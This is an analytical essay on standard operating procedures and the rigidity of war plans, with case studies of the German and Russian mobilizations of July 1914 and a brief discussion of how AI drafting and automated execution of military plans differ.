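# Standard operating procedures, plan rigidity and automated execution in war

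## What routines and war plans are, and four ways a plan can be rigid

A standard operating procedure, or routine, is a fixed way of doing a recurring task that an organization has learned and can perform on order. Armies have thousands of them, from cleaning a rifle to loading a division onto trains. A war plan joins many routines into a sequence that takes forces from their peacetime barracks into battle against a particular enemy. Heads of government decide whether to fight, but at short notice they can order mostly what their armed forces have already prepared. Historians and political scientists have long argued over whether prepared plans pushed governments into wars they might otherwise have avoided, and most of them cite the mobilizations of 1914 first.

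Artificial intelligence can help to write military plans and carry out some of their steps. It might make a plan more rigid by turning it into a sequence that nobody can stop. It might also make new plans so easy to write that leaders no longer need to rely on one prepared in advance.

### Why organizations run on routines

The standard explanation of routines comes from the Carnegie School, a group of scholars around Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert. They argued that nobody can list every possible action, foresee the results of each and pick the best, so people settle for simple rules that work well enough. March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), added that one person can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, whereas an organization can put a different official on each part. Organizations then fit the parts back together largely through routines, which Feldman and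 Rafaeli (2002) class as a form of coordination. For example, a gunner does not need to ask what the ammunition column will do tomorrow, because both have drilled it.

Cyert and March applied the idea to business in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a firm's departments have different goals, and managers cope by attending to one goal at a time without ever settling the conflict. Managers look for a new method only when something has gone wrong, and they look first at methods similar to the old one.

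Routines also serve as memory. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as learning by turning what they infer from past events into routines that guide behavior. A recruit can follow a safety drill without ever hearing of the accident that led to it, and the drill can remain in use after the equipment that caused the accident is gone.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, applied this body of theory to governments. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he examined the idea that a government is less a single rational decision-maker than a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors. His book *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained the organizational-process model more fully. This model treats a state's action as the output of organizations following their routines rather than as one actor's choice.

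In this model, routines shape an action at three points. First, they determine which options exist. Allison noted that China could enter the Korean War in 1950 only because it already had trained, equipped soldiers and the means to get them to North Korea. Second, routines determine how soldiers carry out the chosen option, since a leader's order sets off procedures whose details the leader may never see. Third, they determine much of what leaders know, because organizations gather and pass on information to them in set ways.

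Allison called a cluster of rehearsed routines that together produce one complex action a "program", and the list of programs that an organization has ready its "repertoire". *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes a line from Allison's book that existing programs "exhaust the range of buttons that leaders can push." On this account, leaders can choose which organization will run which program, and where, and can make small changes to it, but they cannot get a program that nobody has rehearsed.

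Over many ordinary cases, a standard response usually works better than treating each case afresh. It can fail in the rare cases that matter most, because these seldom resemble the scenario the organization prepared for. In Allison's example, US Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although they were more likely to be needed to support ground troops in limited wars such as Vietnam.

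*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy (1986), is a standard reference on the link between such routines and the outbreak of war. Routines could contribute to war in four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Leaders may want a limited show of force and find that their army can act only at full scale or not at all. They may approve a step without knowing that it includes an act of war. One side's precautions may look like the start of an attack and set off the other side's plan. Or leaders may have options and understand them, but face a military timetable that leaves too little time for diplomacy. A historian who blames a missing option has to show that a leader wanted it, and one who blames ignorance has to show that a leader was surprised by what his own army did.

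Levy and Vasquez observe in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that the war did much to shape the theory of rigid routines. This makes the war a doubtful test of that theory. They also quote the historian Paul Kennedy's complaint that the war offers enough data to suit any hypothesis a strategist brings to it.

### From the order to the first battle

Detailed war plans are fairly recent. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, points out that Napoleon had no plan to bring his forces specifically to Austerlitz or Jena. Commanders of his day moved their troops around, pursuing or avoiding the enemy, until they saw a good place and time to fight. This became impractical later in the nineteenth century, when armies and the weight of their weapons and supplies had grown enormously.

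Before mobilization, most of the soldiers in a continental army of 1914 were reservists living at home. The state had trained them as conscripts for two or three years and kept them on its books after they left. Mobilization meant calling these men back and equipping their units for war. The war ministry telegraphed the order to its military districts, and posters went up in towns and villages. Reservists had instructions telling them where and when to report. At the depot, a man drew his uniform, boots and rifle and joined a regiment that needed him to reach its wartime strength. Officials meanwhile requisitioned horses from farms, because the guns and wagons could not move without them.

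The next step was deployment, which meant moving the units to where they would fight. Railway officers had worked out in peacetime where each unit would board and the order of the trains on each line. Empty trains had to come back for the next load. The regiments got off at the frontier stations, formed up into divisions and corps, waited for their artillery and supply columns, and marched. Small covering forces might already be fighting, but the main armies could not fight a full battle until deployment was complete. In principle a government could stop after mobilization and hold its army in place, but how far it could do so in practice depended on the plan.

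According to an account of 1914 on HistoryNet, millions of men reported for duty with remarkably little confusion. They probably could not have done so without routines.

Hamilton distrusts the phrase "war plan" because it suggests a finished document that leaders take down from a shelf. He prefers "planning", a process that never ends. France went to war on Plan XVII and Russia on a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule No. 19A, and judging by the numbering, their staffs had revised their work often. He describes much of the planning as murky, with anxious and poorly informed participants making last-minute reversals. This is a useful correction, but plans that are often revised can still be rigid. A staff can rewrite a plan every year and still be unable to change it in a particular week, so a claim that a plan is rigid should specify when.

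### Four kinds of rigidity

The word "rigid" covers at least four properties of a plan, and a plan can have any one of them without the rest.

A plan leaves a *narrow menu* when leaders have few prepared options to choose from at short notice. A village with one bus a day, to one town, has a narrow menu because its residents can only take that bus or stay at home. The arrangement is otherwise flexible, since passengers can get off at any stop and the bus company can change the route next week if enough people complain.

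A plan may be *hard to alter before the start* even if the planners had every option open when they wrote it. In a school timetable, for example, moving one chemistry lesson means finding a free laboratory, which displaces another class, whose teacher is then needed in two rooms at once. The difficulty comes more from the connections among the parts than from their number. The head teacher can still stop the whole timetable at noon by sending everyone home. An army that alters its plan has to spend again some or all of the time, staff and expertise needed to produce an executable plan, and in a crisis time is the scarcest of these.

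A plan is *hard to stop* when leaders lose control of it after it has begun. They may have several plans to choose from and be free to change the chosen one until it starts, but stopping it partway can be worse than carrying on. The irreversible act is the first step in a plan whose effects no later order can undo. Both before and after that point, it matters what kind of stop a leader wants. A halt prevents further steps, while a recall also brings back what has gone out. Changing to a different plan is harder still. The switching cost is whatever an army loses by changing plans after its forces have begun to move. A general might be able to halt his trains in an hour, but every one of them could then be in the wrong place for any other plan.

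Finally, a plan can be *slow to learn*, meaning that the organization that keeps it is slow to correct it. For example, a shop may order the same number of umbrellas every autumn because it ordered that number last autumn. The manager could choose any number, and could change or cancel the order, but the number stays wrong because nobody compares it with sales. Allison thought that organizations changed markedly mostly when leaders who wanted change received a lot of new money, when money was short for a long time, or when a failure was too plain to deny. Franklin Roosevelt compared changing the US Navy to punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, argues instead that routines have great potential for change, even though people often see them, and even define them, as unchanging. Allison and Feldman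 could both be right about the same army, since soldiers may adjust a drill every month while nobody questions the plan's assumption about the enemy.

Reducing one kind of rigidity can make another worse. A staff that goes from one plan to five gives leaders more options, but it now has five sets of timetables to keep current, and unless it also gets more officers, each plan will probably become more out of date. Leaders' ignorance of what a plan contains is a separate problem, because a plan could be flexible in all four respects and still include a step that would horrify the leader who approved it.

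Deliberate commitment is different because the planner wants to lose flexibility. A general who burns the bridge behind his own troops gives up the option of retreat so that the enemy will believe he means to stay. This helps him only if the enemy knows about it, so a secret timetable that limits a government's options deters nobody. The distinction is hard to apply because governments can pretend that a plan constrains them. A minister who would like a war anyway has good reason to tell foreign ambassadors that the generals' plan leaves him no choice. His claim is weak evidence of rigidity unless he first tried to get the plan changed.

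### Do routines make organizations flexible?

Bendor and Hammond accept that routines matter, but dispute the inference that simple rules produce simple behavior. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet it has too many possible games for anyone to play them all. A navy has more kinds of unit than chess has pieces, a destroyer has more procedures than a bishop has moves, and naval operations take place in more varied conditions than a chessboard offers. A short list of routines therefore does not imply a short list of possible actions. They find it odd that Allison himself used chess to illustrate constraint.

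Even a single rule can produce complicated behavior. They give the example of a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = k · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

With k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and an observer would probably think the series was random. Rules can also generate more rules. A defense department that spends a fixed share of its budget on research gets new weapons, and each weapon comes with its own procedures. Bendor and Hammond argue that simple rules produce simple behavior only if the rules are deterministic and linear, there are no random outside disturbances, the rules do not combine in many ways, and higher-level rules do not generate lower-level ones. They doubt that many scholars would claim all of this is true of a real bureaucracy.

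They also argue that an organization can be more reliable than its members. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on one key component. If each team has a probability p of finishing in time, the probability that at least one of n teams does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have an even chance, this is 87.5 percent. They suggest that Allison missed this because he seems to have compared organizations with a perfectly rational individual, whereas Simon had compared them with real people. The navy could hardly have mounted President Kennedy's blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 without routines, even though they may have frustrated him.

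These arguments seriously weaken Allison's claim that the best guess about an organization's next action is its last one, but they count less against the four properties above. The series of numbers is hard to predict, but a leader who wanted a different number could not get it without changing the rule, so behavior can be unpredictable without being flexible. The chess argument is stronger, since recombining routines does create new options. But a chess player looks at the board after every move and chooses again, whereas a mobilization plan fixes thousands of moves in advance, and somebody has to work out any new combination before the trains can run. An army's routines could be combined into a great many plans, but in a crisis its leaders can use only those that a staff has finished or can finish in the days available.

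### Drafting a plan and carrying it out

That makes the speed and cost of staff work important. AI could be used both in staff work and in carrying out the plan. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text on request. An AI agent is a system, often built around such a model, that can use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. An AI planning tool drafts courses of action, which are candidate ways of carrying out a mission, for a commander to compare. The commander may ignore them all. In automated execution, a machine carries out a plan's steps without a new human decision at each one. The difference is like that between navigation software, which suggests a route to a driver, and a self-driving car.

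People often confuse automated drafting of plans with automated execution, partly because the same agent could do both. The two differ in who has authority to act. Automated drafting could widen the menu of options and make a plan easier to change before it starts, but it would not by itself make it possible to call back a missile. Automated execution changes how quickly one step follows another, and so how long anyone has to order a halt before the irreversible act. It need not make stopping harder, because a machine can act on a stop order at once if its designers built in a way to stop it and the order gets through, whereas a telegram to a marching column might arrive too late. A drafting tool might help planners learn by trying hundreds of alternatives and exposing a bad assumption, or it might draw on old plans and copy the assumption into every new one.

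## Did railway timetables cause the war of 1914?

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known argument that military plans caused a war. He wrote in 1963 that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he called his 1969 book on the subject *War by Timetable*.

The crisis he had in mind lasted about five weeks. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed the Serbian government and, with a German promise of support, began shelling Belgrade on 29 July. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany mobilized on 1 August, as did Russia's ally France, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain. Taylor's explanation of why a Balkan quarrel spread so fast comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

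- An army of millions could reach the frontier only by rail, on a schedule that took many months to write.
- Nobody could change the schedule once it had begun to run.
- Leaders believed that starting even a day or so late could be ruinous.
- Therefore, once one great power mobilized, the leaders of the others no longer had a real choice between war and peace.

There is good evidence that the railway schedules took a long time to write and that leaders feared delay. The evidence that nobody could change a schedule is weaker, and the case that the schedules caused the war is weaker still.

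### A year's work on the trains

The General Staff, the officers who planned Germany's wars, rewrote its mobilization orders every year. Each March, before the mobilization year began on 1 April, it prepared new orders for the army corps and the railway line commanders. HistoryNet gives figures of 6,010 railcars and 280 trains for each corps. That is only 21 or 22 cars per train, so the number of trains probably includes supply trains whose cars are missing from the total. HistoryNet also lists 56 German corps, but Germany went to war with closer to 40, which at 280 trains each makes about 11,000 trains.

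A schedule that takes a year to write can still leave room for changes. In yearly exercises, the railway department's officers rerouted trains around broken lines and rescheduled them to suit a new strategic situation, so they could evidently change some things at short notice. On the first evening of mobilization, the Kaiser asked for a much bigger change.

### The evening of 1 August

Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered mobilization at five in the afternoon. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was on his way from the palace to his office when he received an order to come back. The best-known account of what followed is Moltke's own, in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* ("Reflections and Memories"). He wrote it without notes in November 1914, when he was ill and had just lost his post, and he warned that some dates might be wrong.

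Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had reported by telegram that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was offering to keep France out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against it. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the Kaiser were delighted. The Kaiser concluded that Germany now had to fight only Russia, and told Moltke that they would simply deploy the whole army in the east.

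Moltke replied that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. The deployment had taken a full year's hard work to plan, he said, and nobody could alter it once it was settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men in the east with nothing to eat. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

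The argument grew heated, and Moltke stood alone. He pointed out that France was already mobilizing and that two mobilized armies were unlikely to leave each other in peace. Marching into Russia with the French army behind them, he warned, would be a catastrophe. He asked to use the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul temporarily as a guarantee, but the others rejected this as a sign of distrust toward Britain. He eventually won a compromise under which the army would deploy as planned, with most of its strength facing France, and he could then move as much of it east as the Kaiser liked. The Kaiser telegraphed King George V that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand mobilization. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he added that he would refrain from attacking France if it offered him neutrality under a British guarantee.

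The next dispute was over Luxembourg. Under the plan, the 16th Division at Trier was to occupy the country on the first day of mobilization, because the army needed its railways. Bethmann objected that this would threaten France directly and make the British offer worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an aide to order the division not to cross the border. Moltke protested that with every train timed to the minute, any change was bound to do great damage. The Kaiser told him to use other railways. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written order confirming the halt.

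At eleven that night the Kaiser sent for Moltke again and handed him a telegram from George V, who knew nothing of any British guarantee and thought Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. "Now you can do what you want," the Kaiser said. Moltke telegraphed the division to go ahead. Advance units crossed into Luxembourg during the night by bicycle, car and train and met no resistance, according to *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) on the history blog Magistoria.

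Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* blamed "the pull of military schedules" for the war and emphasized Moltke's refusal. The evening as a whole supports the narrower claim that the plan was hard to alter but, at that stage, not hard to stop. By Moltke's own account, the Kaiser's order to halt, sent in one message, held a division at the border for several hours despite Moltke's objections. The Kaiser let the plan go ahead because the British offer had turned out not to exist. Had the offer been real, he would have had a huge army on the French border and a promise that part of it would leave later. France might have accepted that, although Moltke was sure it would not.

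Moltke also believed that the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilization order if Lichnowsky's telegram had come half an hour earlier. If he was right, diplomatic news could still have kept the trains from starting on the afternoon of 1 August.

### Could the army have gone east?

The General Staff kept a second plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, for turning Germany's main strength against Russia, until Moltke cancelled it in 1913. Stein (2021) points out in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that this left Germany unable to fight Russia without fighting France first. HistoryNet claims that a carefully prepared eastern plan existed in August 1914 and that Moltke kept quiet about it, which is hard to reconcile with Stein's account. The staff may still have had the old papers, but it had revised its orders twice since the cancellation, and the train schedules would have been out of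 date.

Railways alone do not explain why Germany had no eastern option. For years the staff had written two sets of schedules for the same network, until Moltke decided to maintain only one. He did not believe that France would stay out of a war between Germany and Russia. He had once told the foreign ministry that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany should declare war on France at once. A second plan must have seemed to him a waste of officers' time. Stein finds that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning, although some of them did not know that it began with an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège.

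General Hermann von Staabs, who headed the railway department in 1914, later disputed what Moltke had told the Kaiser. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), Staabs (1925) used tables and maps to show how his department could have sent four armies east in the first days of the war. According to HistoryNet, this meant moving a million men in ten days. HistoryNet also reports that Moltke never asked Staabs whether the change was possible, and that Staabs wrote the book because he took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department.

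Staabs probably knew the German railways as well as almost anyone, so his calculation deserves some weight. But he had eleven years to work on it and a reputation to defend, and nobody could test it. His problem was also easier than Moltke's, because the Kaiser had wanted the whole army in the east. The plan put seven of Germany's eight armies in the west, and the change Staabs described would have left three or four of them to face France. This was more sensible than the Kaiser's demand and might have partly eased Moltke's fear of an attack from behind.

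Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, notes that many observers think German officers exaggerated the difficulty of turning east. Moltke had a motive to exaggerate, since he thought the move would be strategically disastrous even if the railways could manage it. An expert who considers an order foolish may be tempted to call it impossible. The Kaiser had no second staff to ask and could not tell, at seven in the evening, whether Moltke meant that turning east was impossible or only that it was foolish.

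Historians also disagree about how fixed the western plan was. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, set it out in a December 1905 memorandum. The German armies would go around the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing. They would then turn on Russia, but nobody ever worked out this second half of the plan. Stein describes a plan with a destination for every day, which made the coming war look like a war by timetable. In a 2003 book, the historian Terence Zuber argued that "there never was a 'Schlieffen Plan'", and that Schlieffen's real planning was flexible and basically defensive.

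Many specialists rejected this, but they searched the archives again because of the controversy and found new sources. Moltke had changed the plan substantially. He left the Netherlands out, partly so that Germany could go on trading through it during a blockade, and he assigned eight new divisions to defend Alsace-Lorraine. Some historians now call the plan of 1914 the Moltke plan. Taylor's argument depends little on what Schlieffen meant his 1905 memorandum to be, because in August 1914 the German army had schedules for only one deployment.

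### What a day's delay was worth

Many generals believed that a short delay could be ruinous. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government in the last days of July that every day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometers of French territory. *Military Doomsday Machine* (Herwig 2011) gives that figure and dates the warning to 31 July, while Van Evera gives 10 to 12 miles, which is about the same, and dates it to 29 July. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that every hour of delay made matters worse. A German military writer had claimed in 1898 that an army could hardly ever make up for a single lost day.

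Van Evera traces these fears largely to a widespread belief that the attacker had the advantage in war, since a day's lead matters much less if the defender can hold his ground. The Prussian war minister, General Erich von Falkenhayn, was at times less alarmed than other generals. He thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary because it would still finish before them, though at other moments in the crisis he too wanted to move first.

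Van Evera estimates that any government could really have gained at most two to four days by moving first. He based this on how long each government took to notice the other side's secret preparations and respond. Signs of most major measures reached the other side within about 6 to 18 hours, and a decision followed in a day or two. Russia, for example, ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.

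At Joffre's rate, France would have lost between 30 and 80 kilometers of ground by delaying two to four days. Any French government would have taken that seriously, but it would not necessarily have meant losing the war. The Germans advanced much farther than that in August 1914 and were in retreat by the middle of September.

Governments also gave up time when they had a political reason to. France put off general mobilization until Germany had sent ultimatums to Paris and St. Petersburg, and it kept its troops ten kilometers back from the German border. According to notes from the French cabinet meeting of 30 July, this was for the sake of public opinion, so that the Germans would put themselves in the wrong. According to the German historian Fritz Fischer, Bethmann's generals were impatient to start, but he preferred to let Russia mobilize first so that Germans would think they were defending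 themselves and Britain might stay out. If either government had been certain that one day would decide the war, it would hardly have waited days to influence public opinion.

### Who decided, and in what order

Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious" and thinks it reverses cause and effect. The generals in Vienna, Berlin and St. Petersburg all pressed for mobilization, but in his account they did not succeed until the political leaders had decided on war. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, had asked for war year after year and been refused every time. A handful of people in each capital made the decision, mainly out of concern for their country's power and prestige. In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer similarly concludes from archival sources that Germany's leaders consciously risked war because they thought their position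 in Europe was getting worse.

Italy had a finished railway plan for sending troops to Germany, but the plan did not commit a government that preferred to stay out of the war. As an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, Italy had promised three army corps and two cavalry divisions to help Germany against France. Moltke recalled that the staffs had worked out the transport of these troops in detail, with Austrian help. The troops never left, because the Italian government declared neutrality. Herwig attributes that decision mainly to the foreign minister, Antonio di San Giuliano, and notes that nobody had told Italy's chief of staff what the treaty required. However, Italy could wait more safely than France or Germany because no enemy was about to invade it.

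Armies had also mobilized before 1914 without a war between the great powers. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized in Galicia, next to Russia. The Russian army was horrified when it found out, but the two countries did not fight. *Beginning the Great War* (Mulligan, Otte and Röhl, 2014) discusses why the war came when it did, given that governments had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war. The railways and the habit of detailed planning were much the same in those crises as in 1914, so they cannot by themselves explain why the 1914 crisis led to a general war.

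This point applies less to Germany. Unlike the other powers' plans, the German mobilization plan sent troops into Luxembourg and Belgium almost as soon as mobilization began, so Germany could not mobilize and then wait.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the politicians of 1914 knew what they were risking. Russia's leaders, for instance, agreed on 24 and 25 July to begin preparing for mobilization and tried to keep this secret, which would have been pointless if they had thought the preparations harmless. In his essay in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he remarks that Tuchman's picture of leaders who tried to back away but found that the schedules dragged them forward always had a certain appeal because it cleared the politicians of blame.

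The historian David Stevenson also points to political causes. In a passage that Trachtenberg quotes, he finds that Austria-Hungary had good grounds for making rigorous demands on Serbia. On this reading, the powers had a serious quarrel that faster or slower trains would not have settled. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same collection, goes further. He believes that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement it could have negotiated, and that the exact order of the mobilizations is therefore a distraction.

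### Less choice and less time

Railway schedules could have influenced the decision even though politicians made it. Bethmann said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly keep negotiating, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. Moltke did not need to overrule a chancellor who already thought this way. The war plan had shaped which options the civilian leaders thought they had, and Herwig's point about who decided first cannot settle how much this mattered.

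Taylor's thesis therefore holds only in a weaker form. The schedules limited what German leaders could order and hurried leaders everywhere, but each government still chose whether to go to war. A government could decline to start its plan, as Italy's did, or sometimes interrupt it, as the Kaiser did at Luxembourg.

The effect of hurry is clearest between 29 and 31 July. On the 29th Grey warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, and he held out the prospect of a settlement that would satisfy Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning Bethmann, who had backed Austria-Hungary throughout the crisis, demanded that it accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilization on the evening of the 30th. On the 31st Grey went further and was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the matter if they rejected a reasonable German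 proposal. By then Berlin had learned of the Russian order and was preparing to mobilize.

Trachtenberg largely accepts the argument that Russian mobilization cut short negotiations which would normally have led to an agreement. But he adds that these negotiations had become serious only because the military preparations made war look likely. Bethmann had assumed that the Russians were bluffing, and he changed course after hearing that they had begun to mobilize against Austria-Hungary. Slower railways might have given the diplomats another week to reach a settlement, or might just have let everyone put off the difficult concessions.

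## A plan with one option: Russia's missing partial mobilization

On the evening of 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II stopped a general mobilization and ordered one against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals objected that they had no plan for a partial mobilization and that improvising one would ruin the plan they did have. On 30 July he ordered general mobilization instead of the partial one he had wanted, which cut the negotiations short. This is a better example of plans limiting leaders' options than the German case, because Russian ministers had been discussing a partial mobilization for most of a week, whereas the Kaiser asked for a war in the east on a single evening because of a false report.

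### From 24 to 30 July

Historians of that week rely heavily on the memoir of General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the mobilization section of the Russian General Staff. He wrote it in exile after the Russian civil war. In *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as Provocation"), Tarasov (2023) describes how writers in several countries used the memoir to argue over who had started the war. Tarasov also warns that Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one officer who had known from the beginning that Russia would have to fight Germany. The German archivist Frantz summarized the memoir in the early 1920s in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* ("The Russian Mobilization of 1914"). Frantz blamed Russia for the war but thought Dobrorolsky's account of the staff's problem was sound.

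On 24 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, received the text of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, seventeen hours after Vienna delivered it in Belgrade. In *The July Crisis*, Sazonov (1914) explained that Serbia could not carry out some of the demands and that others were incompatible with the dignity of an independent state. The ministers met that day and decided to mobilize four of Russia's military districts, Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. According to 1914-1918-online, the Tsar and a second council confirmed the decision the next morning. The mobilization would begin only if Austria-Hungary used force against Serbia, and Sazonov would choose the date.

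Also on the 24th, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, told Dobrorolsky to bring him the papers for a partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky replied that the staff's work for 1914 did not provide for one. Yanushkevich came to agree that the idea was dangerous, but he could not persuade the Tsar. Dobrorolsky called the next three days a torment for the optimists. He counted Sazonov among them, and Sazonov kept recommending partial mobilization at court.

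Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia announced that it would mobilize the four districts the next day. Van Evera thinks the Russians wanted to reinforce their warnings to Vienna and to offset actual and feared Austrian preparations. In his account, the officers told their civilian superiors after this announcement that no plan existed. General Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, warned the Tsar that the army would need a long time to recover before mobilizing further. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that once a partial mobilization began, a general one "could not be put into operation". If Dobrorolsky's dates are also right, the staff had known about the problem for four days before anyone put it so bluntly to Sazonov. By that evening Sazonov had given up hope of avoiding a general war, and the staff prepared both orders for the Tsar to sign.

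On the morning of the 29th, Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolsky a general mobilization order signed by the Tsar. Three ministers also had to sign it, and collecting their signatures took most of the day. The interior minister was praying in his office when Dobrorolsky called. The navy minister could not believe the order and said that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. At half past nine that night, the telegraph office was ready to transmit the order when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop it. The Tsar had just received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and wanted the partial mobilization instead. That order went out at about midnight. The Tsar sent word that he took full responsibility and that the generals had done all they could to change his mind.

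The halt worked, though perhaps not everywhere. Earlier that day Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization and that a formal order would follow. Frantz assumes other districts received the same notice, and suspects this is why General Scheidemann, the corps commander at Grodno, near the German border, mobilized his troops on the 30th without waiting for the order.

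On the 30th Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov to try again, arguing that the Kaiser might get France to promise neutrality, then declare war while the Russian army was stuck halfway through a partial mobilization. The Tsar resisted, saying he did not want to be responsible for thousands of deaths, but gave way in the afternoon. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich and told him to issue his orders and then disappear for the rest of the day, presumably so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind. The general order went out shortly after six, about eighteen hours after the partial one.

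Sazonov had hoped to keep the general mobilization quiet. The next morning the German ambassador astonished the foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters calling up reservists. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, concluded that Sazonov had not known the army would put up posters, and might have been less willing to recommend the mobilization if he had.

### Warsaw, Moscow and Kazan

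Judging by how the Russian army was organized, a minister could reasonably have supposed that it could mobilize against Austria-Hungary without also mobilizing against Germany. Since 1900, according to 1914-1918-online's article on Russian war planning, the staff had grouped the western armies into a northern front against Germany and a southern front against Austria-Hungary. The initial plan for 1914 sent four armies against the Austrians in Galicia, the Austrian province north of the Carpathians, and two against East Prussia.

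The army called up its men by district, and the districts did not match the fronts. Russian Poland, which formed most of the Warsaw district, stuck out westward between East Prussia and Galicia. Mobilizing the district would have alarmed Germany, so the ministers left it out. But the district also bordered the northern side of Galicia, and Dobrorolsky pointed out that Russia would have to leave that stretch of frontier uncovered. Warsaw was also the region's railway hub, and without it an army facing Austria-Hungary would have needed a completely new deployment plan.

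The Moscow and Kazan districts caused a different problem. They were deep in the interior, but many of their units were supposed to deploy in the Warsaw district, on either the Prussian or the Galician border. Keeping to the schedule would send these units to the one place the government wanted to leave alone, while changing it meant finding them another destination and the trains to get there.

These two districts also contained most of the reservists whom units elsewhere needed. Suppose a man living near Kazan belonged to a regiment at Warsaw. A clerk carrying out the partial order could leave him at home or put him into a local unit that was short of men. If the clerk reassigned him and the Tsar ordered general mobilization three days later, the Warsaw regiment would be waiting for a man who was already on his way to Kiev. Nobody could correct thousands of such cases by telegram, and the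 trains for the first group would be in the way of the trains for the second.

According to Tarasov, Dobrorolsky wrote in his 1929 book that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay, but that catastrophe would have come if a general mobilization had followed. His objection was therefore to the switch from one to the other. Russia could have called up the men for a war with Austria, although it had no good plan for deploying them, but changing to a war with Germany would then have lost time that the generals thought Russia could not spare.

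### Why nobody had prepared the option

The staff may have lacked the capacity to plan for two wars. The historian Evgeny Sergeev finds that the Russian leadership, and Nicholas II in particular, never managed to combine the work of different departments into an agreed strategic plan. The army was also reforming its procedures, and hoped that by the end of 1914, about five months after the crisis, each district would be able to mobilize independently. That would have removed much of the difficulty with the reservists.

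Lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the problem was not new. In a passage that Tarasov quotes, the historian Sean McMeekin says that the politician Vladimir Kokovtsov pointed out in November 1912 that a mobilization against Austria-Hungary could not work without Warsaw. The staff then had about twenty months to prepare a version that would work, and probably did not do so because it had decided that other tasks mattered more.

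The officers thought so because they expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Bethmann had said publicly in 1912 that Germany would fight if a third country attacked its ally, and Russian intelligence officers were reporting on lectures in Germany that prepared the public for war with Russia. Yanushkevich later said that the Germans wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming, and that a partial mobilization would have left the German frontier open. Russia also had to consider its alliance with France, since a plan that ignored Germany would have been of little use to the French. According to 1914-1918-online, the convention of 1892 required Russia to start concentrating 700,000 to 800,000 men as soon as the countries of the Triple Alliance began to mobilize.

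Van Evera also argues that if the officers thought a partial mobilization would be dangerous, they had a reason not to plan one, because civilians might then choose it. He admits that there is little direct evidence of why the plan did not exist, and infers the motive from what the officers said on related subjects. He finds some support in the historian L. C. F. Turner, who thought the officers had exaggerated the difficulty when they advised the civilians. Officers who had left out an option because they feared its use would naturally also say that nobody could improvise it. Dobrorolsky's later statement that the four districts could have mobilized without delay fits this suspicion.

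Van Evera cites the historian Dominic Lieven for the contrary view of the officers' advice. The technical case supports Lieven, since the exposed Galician frontier and the misplaced reservists were real problems. Frantz accepted them as real, though he had no wish to excuse the Russians. Even if the officers exaggerated these problems, that would not prove that anyone had left out the plan on purpose. Moltke, too, may have overstated a real difficulty.

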